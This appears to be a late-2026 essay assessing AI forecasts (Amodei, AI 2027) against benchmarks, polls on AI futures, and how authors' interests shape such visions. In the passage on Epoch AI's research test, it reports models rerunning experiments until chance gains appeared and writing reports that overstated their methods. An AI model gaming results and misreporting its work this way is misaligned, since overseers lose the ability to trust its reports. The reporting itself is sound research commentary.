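He wanted a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and one of his examples was proving unsolved theorems. AI has clearly done this. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard for computers. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, was found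 with AI. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes.

Another of Amodei's examples was writing difficult software from scratch. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. The models usually matched or beat skilled humans on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But models do worse when answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI has probably reached Amodei's level in mathematics and is close to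 it in programming, but not in most fields.

He also expected AI to do anything a person can do remotely, and to do it better than the most capable humans. The Remote Labor Index tests something easier. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Progress has been extremely fast, but the model still falls short of an ordinary professional on most projects.

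His definition includes working alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues now put it at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and find that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach a 40-hour week in about two months.

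It is harder to say whether a model could do 27 hours of somebody's actual job. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time was robust but the horizons were much less so. If the people who set the human times were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

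An employer would also want success more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a test, but this one is very large. Amodei's condition therefore looks met for days of well-defined software work, but not yet for weeks of work in general.

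Amodei required only that AI be able to operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, not that it have a body. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests, so AI at least partly meets this condition. None of these tests shows whether a company could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, or whether the copies would work together as well as people do. Amodei expected computing clusters to be large enough to run that many copies only by about 2027.

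### Whether AI can do research yet

Amodei's hopes for medicine depend most on AI doing research, and his "virtual biologist" would have to think of an idea, test it and report the result honestly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of these abilities in AI research. Epoch AI's researchers took a training method that humans had recently published and that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent a method that improved on an existing one.

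Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignored how much its method slowed training. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier work. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their methods look newer and more useful than they were. Two newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did not match it either. This was one task, and Owen and Bye stress how much better recent models are than those of a year earlier. But a virtual biologist that behaved this way would create work for the humans checking its results.

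In a broader test, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. It concluded that AI could not yet automate its work (summarised in Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

AI can speed up research a great deal without doing a whole project alone. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help competitors.

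Public models therefore don't yet meet Amodei's whole definition, though they meet parts of it that many people would have thought absurd in 2024. His definition is detailed enough to check how close AI has come to meeting it. But no outcome could have proved his timing wrong, because he said only that powerful AI *could* arrive as early as 2026 and gave no probability.

### How the dated predictions of *AI 2027* turned out

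*AI 2027* gives specific dates and numbers. Its story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs from 2025 to the arrival of superintelligence in 2027. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely year, though they also thought AGI would more likely than not come later. Readers who took the date as a confident forecast probably reacted to the detail much as the forecasters in Istanbul did.

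Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared their story with events.

| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, up from 72% | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company has revenue of $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth that by October |
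| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The leading American companies were within about two months of one another |
| Personal-assistant agents appear but struggle to win many users | This happened |

On the coding test, AI made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and they judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on track. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate from 65% to about 75%.

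The grade depends partly on how the graders average the predictions. The AI Futures Project got 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of its fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power. A simple average over all fifteen gives 75%. One of the published graphs also showed the wrong curve for time horizons. Actual progress was slightly ahead of the intended curve but only two-thirds as fast as the published one. The AI Futures Project disclosed all of this, which is a good reason to trust it. But the discrepancies mean that numbers and dates are not enough to settle how accurate a detailed story was.

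In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put progress on this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. They now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development.

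Naam thinks the same scenario is far too optimistic about the length of tasks that AI can do in real workplaces. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks. But they disagree about what happens next, and Anthropic removed the strongest evidence for the faster view.

The record of other forecasters suggests that readers shouldn't dismiss a prediction just because it sounds extreme. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and people with excellent records at predicting world events underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

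### From capabilities to benefits

If company leaders have been roughly right about AI's abilities, that gives some support to their promises about what those abilities will do for people. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance of powerful AI by 2030, and a 40% chance that such an AI would then lead to cures for most cancers within ten years. The chance of both was 20%. If powerful AI arrives on time, the chance of the cures rises to 40%, but only because we now know that powerful AI has arrived. We have not yet learned anything about whether it will lead to the cures.

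If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, Amodei's medical predictions could not fairly be judged until five years later, at the end of 2031. The fact that AI hasn't cured cancer in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against them, just as an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be weak evidence that AI will soon cure cancer.

The proofs are especially weak evidence about medicine or politics. A computer can check a proof without anyone having to grow cells, recruit patients or persuade a parliament. Most of the limits Amodei lists, such as slow experiments and laws on clinical trials, hardly apply to mathematics. AI is also easiest to train on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so it has improved fastest in the work that is least like running a health system.

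The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring a benefit, because it tests whether a piece of work would satisfy a customer. A score of 100% would show that customers could get good work from AI, but not whether the freelancers found other jobs or whether customers in poor countries could afford the service.

An author's record is also weaker evidence outside the subject where they earned it. Amodei has worked professionally in AI, biology and neuroscience, but he calls himself an informed amateur on economic development. He could be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether African economies can grow by 20% a year. The threat analysts also relied on much the same forecasts of AI capabilities as he did. An AI that can find new medicines by 2030 makes his hopes more plausible, but also his fear that someone will use AI to make a biological weapon.

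## Whether positive visions appeal to people and move them to act

Someone who finds both Amodei's hopes and his fears plausible still has to decide whether to do anything about them. Amodei's view that people need hope as well as fear could be wrong if people don't like the futures that AI companies describe, or if they like them but still don't act.

### The argument from loss aversion

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. One of its main claims is *loss aversion*, the tendency for losing something to hurt more than gaining the same thing pleases. Many people refuse a coin toss that would win them $150 or lose them $100, though it would earn them $25 on average. In 1992 they estimated that losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as gains.

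If people weighed losses from AI 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a threat to take away $1,000 would move them as much as a promise of $2,250. Anyone who wanted public support for safety rules would then do better to write warnings than positive visions.

But the experiments on gambles differ from the choice about AI in important ways. Participants knew the odds and had only their own money at stake. Experts disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe, and one person's efforts will hardly change those odds. Refusing a bet also takes no work, whereas campaigning for a treaty takes years, and people can dread an outcome without knowing what to do about it.

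It is also unclear what counts as a loss. A cure for cancer is a gain compared with today, but a patient who expects the cure in 2035 would experience a delay as a loss. The promise of a world without work combines a gain with a loss. Suppose a woman would value a generous income from AI at 60, and values what her job gives her besides money, such as colleagues and being needed, at 40. She gains 20 if AI replaces her job with the income, but if losses count double, the exchange feels like a loss of 20 (60 − 80 = −20).

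Loss aversion may explain why a positive vision puts people off, even if they would be better off in it by their own reckoning. In the discussion of *the other side of the tidal wave*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one person calls it a red flag when powerful processes replace everything in someone's life, and thinks people would be much less calm if they pictured a smaller change, such as being forced to move to New York City. Another replies that a good AI future could keep much of what people value now, including hard work towards things that matter to them. A vision that made this clear would give loss-averse readers less to object to.

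### What frightening and hopeful messages do

Public campaigns are a closer comparison than gambles. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers on frightening messages, many of them about health. On average the messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so someone who saw one had about a 58% chance of scoring higher than someone who didn't. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

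So fear does move people, at least a little. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* gives a reason to expect this. It calls a dystopia "a utopian vision in disguise" because people can steer away from a society they dread, much as they steer towards one they want.

Hopeful messages sometimes work better than warnings. In a 2012 review of health messages, Gallagher and Updegraff found that describing the benefits of prevention, such as exercising or giving up smoking, changed behaviour slightly more than describing the harms of neglecting it. This may not apply to visions of advanced AI, because people who take up exercise can expect to benefit themselves and don't need a government to agree.

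Climate change is more like AI in this respect. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information increased people's sharing of a message the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased policy support the most, but by only 2.6%. Participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees. None of the interventions made people do more of it, and several made them do less.

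An author who wants attention may therefore do well with a warning. But neither fear nor thoughts of future generations did much to get people to take the action that required effort, which is a reason to doubt that a better essay about AI, whether a warning or a positive vision, would produce a movement.

### Imagining an ideal society

For one experiment in *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) assigned 201 Americans to four groups to test the effects of utopian thinking. Three groups wrote about their idea of the best possible society, and two of these also answered questions about that society or the present one. The fourth group wrote nothing. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to take steps such as donating, volunteering or talking to friends about the need for change.

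| Average score | Wrote about an ideal society | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to act for change (out of 7) | 4.76 | 4.34 |
| Satisfaction with society | 2.61 | 3.18 |
| Belief that the present system is fair | 3.15 | 3.75 |
| Wish to escape into fantasy (out of 7) | 4.34 | 4.24 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. The effect on willingness to act was 0.34 standard deviations, about as large as the average effect of a frightening message.

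Another experiment, with 197 people, tested whether order matters. Some described their ideal society and then the present one, and others did the reverse. Those who began with the ideal became more willing to act, while those who began with the present were no more willing than people who had written only about an ordinary day or about society as it is. Describing the ideal alone worked as well as describing it first, perhaps because people who picture a perfect society automatically compare it with their own.

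These results support Amodei only weakly. Fernando and colleagues measured participants' stated intentions within minutes of the writing task, and didn't check whether anyone later gave money or time. The experiments were also rather small. Participants wrote about their own utopias, whereas readers of *Machines of Loving Grace* get someone else's, and Karnofsky's survey suggests that people are much harder to please with other people's utopias.

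Because utopian thinking also lowered people's satisfaction, a company that persuades people to imagine a world without poverty may make them angrier about poverty now, and about companies. They would be more willing to act, but perhaps by campaigning for higher taxes on AI. The experiments provide no evidence that utopian thinking makes people support whoever encouraged it.

### How a pleasant fantasy can replace effort

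Research on personal goals suggests the opposite. In *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, Kappes and Oettingen (2011) ran four experiments in which they asked some people to imagine a future going wonderfully. They measured energy partly by systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise as people prepare for effort. Idealised fantasies left people with less energy than negative fantasies, neutral fantasies or fantasies that questioned the desired future. In the last experiment, students who imagined a splendid week ahead felt less energetic and got less done that week. Kappes and Oettingen favour the explanation that people enjoy the imagined success and stop preparing to achieve it.

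Expecting success is different from fantasising about it. Oettingen and Mayer (2002) studied graduates who were looking for work. Two years later, those with the most positive fantasies about their careers had sent fewer applications, received fewer job offers and earned less, while those who had thought they were *likely* to succeed had done better. Even writers who only want to inspire people therefore have a reason to care about plausibility, because an argument that a good future can be reached may inspire readers more than further description of its appeal.

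The two sets of experiments are compatible. Fernando's group asked whether people wanted to change society, while Kappes and Oettingen mostly measured people's energy for things they had to do themselves. A vision could make a reader want a better world and also reduce their energy to work for it by making it feel partly achieved.

A 2013 study of charity by Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen found that people who had imagined a crisis ending happily were less willing to help when asked for a lot of money, time or effort, but not when asked for a little. On that evidence, readers of an appealing essay about AI might sign a petition but be less willing to attend two years of committee meetings.

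Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*, in which people picture their wish fulfilled and then the main obstacle to it. Wang, Wang and Gai (2021) combined 21 studies of a version that adds a plan ("if the obstacle appears, I will do this") and found a benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations. Those studies covered goals like studying and exercising, not reforming society.

Suppose a vision opens with a village clinic where nobody dies of tuberculosis any more. An author using this method would then say that the drug exists but no government has agreed to pay for it, and tell readers which vote is coming up and whom they could write to. Obstacles also give the people in a utopia something to do, which counters the complaint that utopias are dull.

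Describing obstacles can also discourage readers. Mental contrasting strengthens commitment when people think they have a good chance of succeeding and weakens it when they don't. An author who admits that forty governments must cooperate will lose readers who think those governments never will. Losing them is harmful only if they are wrong. If they're right, the admission saves them from wasting years on a hopeless campaign, and hiding the obstacle to keep their support would mislead them.

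### What the public thinks of AI's promised futures

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of attitudes to AI, because small changes in wording can shift the answers a lot. All five found more people negative than positive. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. Views in other countries are less negative. When Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned.

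Americans still see some benefits in AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports optimism about scientific advances alongside worry about jobs, and a preference for slowing AI development over stopping it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports five polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

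Those polls mostly asked about AI as it is or about its dangers. The polling firm Blue Rose Research instead asked roughly 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies would regard as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 65% opposed a world without work, 20% welcomed it and 15% were unsure. In the same poll, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would press a button to stop AI from advancing if they could.

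Teslo concludes that people are rejecting AI "gone right", at least in its social and economic effects. She adds that many people in the industry put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, so they are asking everyone else to run that risk for an outcome most people don't want.

Her conclusion is probably too strong when applied to work. Somebody who hears "a world without work" may picture having no income or nothing to do. It would help to know how many of the 65% would still object if their income were guaranteed and anyone who liked working could continue. The answers about who makes decisions are harder to explain away, because greater wealth would not give people back the decisions an AI had taken over. The answers to the button question also fit poorly with CBS News' finding that people would rather slow AI than stop it, which illustrates why Roser distrusts any single wording.

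Together, the polls suggest that some parts of these visions of AI are popular, such as Amodei's cures for diseases, and others are unpopular, such as an economy that no longer needs people or a government run by machines. A reader could want all the cures and still oppose a vision that includes the unpopular parts.

Polls of this kind can't show whether a vision would change anyone's mind. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closer, with three experiments involving 10,800 people in all. Participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more whichever headlines they saw. This weakens the objection that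 threat analyses distract people from other concerns. But the experiments measured worry rather than action, and they tested headlines about benefits rather than a detailed account of a good society.

### Piper, Hanania and the demand for something better

In November 2026 two American writers disagreed about whether the futures people imagine with AI are good enough. The journalist Kelsey Piper had published an essay in The Argument, *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, about a future in which AI goes well and makes the world enormously rich. In a passage that Hanania (2026) quotes in *Humans Were Never in Control*, she writes that futurists imagine an economy growing a hundredfold or a thousandfold, yet "not all that much that most of us can look forward to". She thinks AI that powerful ought to let people build a world they are eager to live in, instead of one they are resigned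 to. Hanania found this annoying and subtitled his reply "Stop demanding the impossible".

Piper's argument works only if the futurists' worlds are as unappealing as she thinks, a better world is possible with the same technology, and somebody is in a position to choose it. The Blue Rose poll is some evidence that the futurists' worlds are unappealing, since most respondents didn't want to give up work or control. But people might dread such a world and then enjoy it, as some do with retirement.

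That last condition may fail soon. Piper (2026) warns in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that OpenAI and Anthropic mean to hand most AI research to AI systems within about two years, leaving people to read the systems' reports. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found that many people in San Francisco regard a permanent "handover" of humanity's direction to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. If that is the plan, people need to demand a better future before the handover.

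Hanania's title answers Piper only if people would lose little control because they never had much. This is partly true, since nobody voted for the industrial revolution and no government steered it. But people who can't control history as a whole may still be able to refuse particular terms. British workers couldn't stop the factories from coming, yet they campaigned for shorter hours and won a ten-hour day for women and young people in 1847. They had some leverage because the factories needed their labour, and people whom the economy doesn't need would have less.

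His subtitle holds only if people can't have the wealth without the parts they dislike. That depends partly on how much wealth they insist on. Suppose an economy run entirely by AI would grow a thousandfold, while one in which humans still made the important decisions would grow only a hundredfold because humans are slow. The second society would give up 90% of its possible output. But if each doubling of income is worth about the same, a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings and a hundredfold increase is nearly seven. The slower society would therefore keep two-thirds of the benefit, and many of the people in the Blue Rose poll would presumably accept that.

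They might not get the chance, because if one country keeps humans in charge and its rival doesn't, the rival could soon have ten times the output and an army to match. Piper's better world would then require countries to agree to give up some growth, and the charge of demanding the impossible is hardest to dismiss here.

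## How authors' interests shape the visions they publish

AI companies, like countries, would lose something if people chose slower growth, because they would make fewer sales. The heads of those companies wrote the best-known descriptions of what fast growth will bring. Critics who study these descriptions mostly use the concept of the sociotechnical imaginary, which Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced in 2009 to compare nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The American government presented itself as the responsible guardian of a dangerous technology, while the South Korean government tied reactors to national development. In both countries, people who accepted the vision also accepted who would be in charge.

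Barkett applies the concept to AI companies and points out that voters can replace a government whose vision they dislike, but not the management of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Promises about technology can also be self-fulfilling. If a company promises to transform medicine, it may attract investors and scientists who help it succeed. An unknown blogger who made the same promise probably wouldn't attract them. So who wrote a vision can affect how plausible it is.

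### Four moves in two essays

Barkett compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and finds four rhetorical moves in both.

In *self-exemption*, an author criticises the hype about AI and then adds to it. Amodei says he wants to avoid propaganda and grandiosity, then predicts doubled lifespans and an "eternal 1991", a lasting victory for liberal democracy. Altman admits that the story won't be entirely positive, but returns to the benefits in the same sentence. Barkett doesn't accuse either of bad faith, but argues that Amodei's preface doesn't narrow his later claims as ordinary hedging would. That criticism is too harsh, because Amodei does limit some of his claims, such as those about how much the poorest countries will gain.

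*Teleological naturalisation* means presenting AI as where history was heading anyway. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and puts the Intelligence Age next. His summary of decades of research, "deep learning worked", leaves out who paid for it and what else they could have funded. Amodei uses Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a man from a free and cooperative society beats an emperor at a game meant to reward ruthlessness. Amodei infers that values like freedom and cooperation tend to win, and that AI could help them win sooner. Anyone who wants to stop AI then seems to be resisting moral progress. But historians could test Amodei's claim, which he describes as at least a statistical tendency, while they could not test Altman's list of ages.

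In *qualified acknowledgement*, the author admits a problem and quickly dismisses it. Altman mentions lost jobs, then says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. The comparison shows that people can move on when one kind of work disappears, but it doesn't show what they would do if machines could also take the new jobs. Barkett treats Amodei's five limits on intelligence as a longer version of the same move. Amodei didn't use a model to produce his speed-ups of ten or even a thousand times, and Barkett thinks the numbers make a guess look like a calculation. They are guesses, but McCarty and Teslo could say exactly where they disagreed with Amodei because he had written down his reasoning.

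Barkett calls the last move *implicit indispensability*. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or investors, yet each describes a future that people could hardly reach without a company like the author's. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the people who build AI. Poor people in Africa appear as the main beneficiaries, but never as people who might decide what to build. The essays also present their suffering as a consequence of delay, so critics, rather than the companies, have to justify their position. This seems to be Barkett's best point, since readers can check what the essays omit.

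Barkett thinks that competitors would normally try to sound different, so the rhetorical moves their essays share must come at least partly from the position both companies occupy. Barkett accepts a simpler explanation, that both men were reassuring investors and regulators, as part of the reason, but argues that the essays also create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, which their authors then fill.

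Two essays can't settle whether the AI companies' position explains the moves in them. Barkett proposes to study other AI companies next, but rivals often profit from the same story. Essays by people with no AI company would be a better test, because if the same moves appear in those essays, the companies' position can't explain them. There is already some evidence that people outside AI companies make one of these moves, presenting AI as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, in which all four governments did so.

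### Counting optimism in fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina used a larger sample and counted sentences to look for the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", Pérez-Urbina's term for excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complex social problems. Pérez-Urbina began with 19 leaders of AI companies and investment firms, found 32 suitable texts, and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject.

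Pérez-Urbina then gave sentences one or more codes. A sentence promising that technology will bring prosperity to all mankind gets one code for describing a utopia and another for treating technology as the driver of progress. Other codes mark sentences that contradict the doctrine, or record how the author responds to a worry about AI. Each code has a weight of one or two, and Pérez-Urbina adjusts the totals for the length of the text. The two metrics are

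adherence = pro − anti,

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti).

Suppose a text scores 10 for the doctrine and 5 against it. Its adherence is 5 and its balance is 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33. A text that argues only one side has a balance of 0, and an evenly divided one has a balance of 0.5.

The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine and was fairly one-sided, but the texts varied very widely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and both of Andreessen's texts were strongly in favour, Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were strongly against, and a 2017 essay by the investor Vinod Khosla was close to neutral. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the claim that technology drives progress. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks. The other 13 texts did, but each followed this with something that supported the doctrine, such as a technical fix.

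The texts differed more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Five of the seven authors had higher adherence in their later text, and four of those five had also become less balanced. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, wrote in 2020 about why governments should regulate AI and in 2025 about a golden age of innovation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, was the only one who moved the other way. Pérez-Urbina links the general shift to impressive new models, commercial competition and rivalry with China.

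The trend is weaker than it sounds because, with two texts per author, a difference in topic can look like a change of mind. Amodei's 2023 text was a speech about safety at a safety summit, and his 2024 text was an essay about benefits, so his score was bound to rise. Pérez-Urbina warns about this problem, but the selection rules made it worse by favouring pairs of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article.

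The codes also measure rhetoric rather than accuracy, so an author who answers a worry with a counterargument scores higher for adherence even if the counterargument is correct. For example, an executive who showed worried critics that AI wouldn't use up all the world's fresh water would score as more devoted to the doctrine. Pérez-Urbina apparently coded the texts by himself, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed.

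Pérez-Urbina also identifies a milder attitude, "Benign Techno-Optimism", in *Machines of Loving Grace* and in an article by Suleyman. These authors have very high hopes for technology, but they deny that it brings progress by itself and propose non-technical remedies, such as laws. Pérez-Urbina finds this attitude less worrying but wonders whether it could still deflect more radical criticism.

The two studies disagree about Amodei's essay. Pérez-Urbina places it far from Altman's because of its concessions, while Barkett counts the concessions as part of the technique that makes the two alike. Barkett may be right, but this interpretation is hard to test. If an executive who ignores risks is serving the company and one who discusses them is serving it more cleverly, nothing an executive writes could count as evidence against it.

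Neither study has data on readers, a limitation acknowledged in both, so they can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone or whether legislators acted on them.

### What companies stand to gain

Altman and Amodei left the money out of their essays, but it is easier to see now. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and raised about $81 billion, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. By the end of the day, investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

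A valuation like that depends heavily on what investors expect from AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they see a 20% chance the company will one day be worth $8 trillion and an 80% chance it will be worth $0.2 trillion. Without discounting for the wait, its value today is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = $1.76 trillion. If an inspiring essay raised the chance of the higher value from 20% to 21%, the company would be worth $78 billion more, almost as much as the offering raised.

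Anthropic has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the company's core plan as having AI improve AI, which the company thinks it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. A future in which people chose to leave most research to humans would be bad for that business, even if it were pleasant to live in. This gives readers a reason to ask whether Amodei would have described such a future if he had found it attractive, though it doesn't make his hopes for medicine false.

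A company gains if lawmakers think AI is too valuable to ban and too complicated for anyone but the companies to manage. It may even welcome strict testing requirements if it can afford them and smaller rivals can't. Companies also compete for a small number of researchers, who can earn a fortune at any of them and may choose the one whose purpose they admire.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that Anthropic lists the reputation of Amodei, its chief executive, among the risks to its business. An essay on his personal website is therefore partly company business.

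Some facts suggest that money isn't the only motive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its profits against a stated public purpose. Fortune reported in October 2026 that each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters and pays them nothing. Someone could give away a fortune and still want very much to help decide how AI develops.

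Companies can also influence which visions appear without telling anyone what to write. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that all three directors of the institute that published Cave's essay are senior figures at Google or its AI laboratory, and that one is also the institute's managing editor. The directors expect contributors to disagree with one another, but an editor can still shape a collection by choosing whom to invite, even if every contributor is sincere.

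### What campaigners and safety researchers stand to gain

People who warn about AI have interests too. A researcher who studies how AI might cause human extinction needs grants from people who think it could. If the researcher decided the danger was small, the grants and the invitations to advise governments might stop.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that AI safety research gets too much money and attention, citing $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to it. They also argue that warnings about extinction suit AI companies, because the companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it kills everyone. A warning about biased hiring software, by contrast, could cost a company money next year.

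That point applies only to warnings that come without demands. A campaigner who wants to ban superintelligence is asking companies to give up what their investors hope to own. AlgorithmWatch also has an interest, because it works on present harms and would benefit if funders moved their money to that work.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think influential people in Silicon Valley bring alarming claims into science and gain attention, political power and investment by doing so. Their account of who gains is sometimes confused. They write that Andreessen's ties to the American vice-president helped bring existential risk into policymaking, though Andreessen's manifesto treats people who fear such risk as opponents. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues more polemically that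 existential risk research serves the technology industry, which has helped pay for it.

It's hard to tell from funding alone whether the money or the belief came first. A rich donor who already fears extinction will pay people who share that fear, and many of them would hold the same view without the money. The same is true of engineers who join an AI company because they expect it to cure diseases. Better evidence would come from people who changed jobs. If researchers regularly became less worried after their grants ended, or more worried after they sold their shares, readers would have reason to suspect that money had affected the researchers' judgement.

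In one share offering, Anthropic raised about 240 times Open Philanthropy's $336 million. But bias depends on what one person stands to lose, and a researcher whose only salary comes from a grant may feel more pressure than a billionaire with plenty of other options.

### Writers with nothing to sell

Even an independent writer with no product and perhaps no grant has readers to keep. People who subscribe to a newsletter for its author's excitement about AI may leave if the author becomes gloomy, and readers of a gloomy newsletter may dislike good news.

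An author's self-image can shape their view of AI even without an audience. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, notices that he is drawn to whatever beliefs would make him the sort of person he wants to be. He is cheerful, likes markets and thinks technology has made life far better, so he would like AI to make the world very strange but not dangerous. When he walks past his local bookshop in Washington, the shop feels real and the arguments about AI risk feel like a word game. He compares choosing beliefs in this way to filling a plate at a buffet with a little of each outlook he finds tasteful.

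Masley thinks the same instinct would have led him to play down both world wars before they began. But he doesn't conclude that the frightening view is always right. When the school where he taught received an anonymous threat, he went to work anyway, because such threats are nearly always empty and the drive there was more dangerous. In early 2020, about a week and a half before COVID closed the school, he told his pupils to take their belongings home every day. He based the first decision on how often such threats are real, and the second on how fast COVID was spreading.

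Writers can feel the same pull toward pessimism or skepticism, because some people like to be the one who saw disaster coming and others like to be the one who can't be fooled. A writer who scoffs at every promise about AI may be protecting a reputation, just as Masley was. Readers can't see these motives, and no rule requires anyone to disclose them, so a writer who declares no financial interest has told readers only part of what they need to know.

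### How much to discount a claim

Nobody has measured how far financial interests distort essays about the future, but researchers have measured it in medicine and finance.

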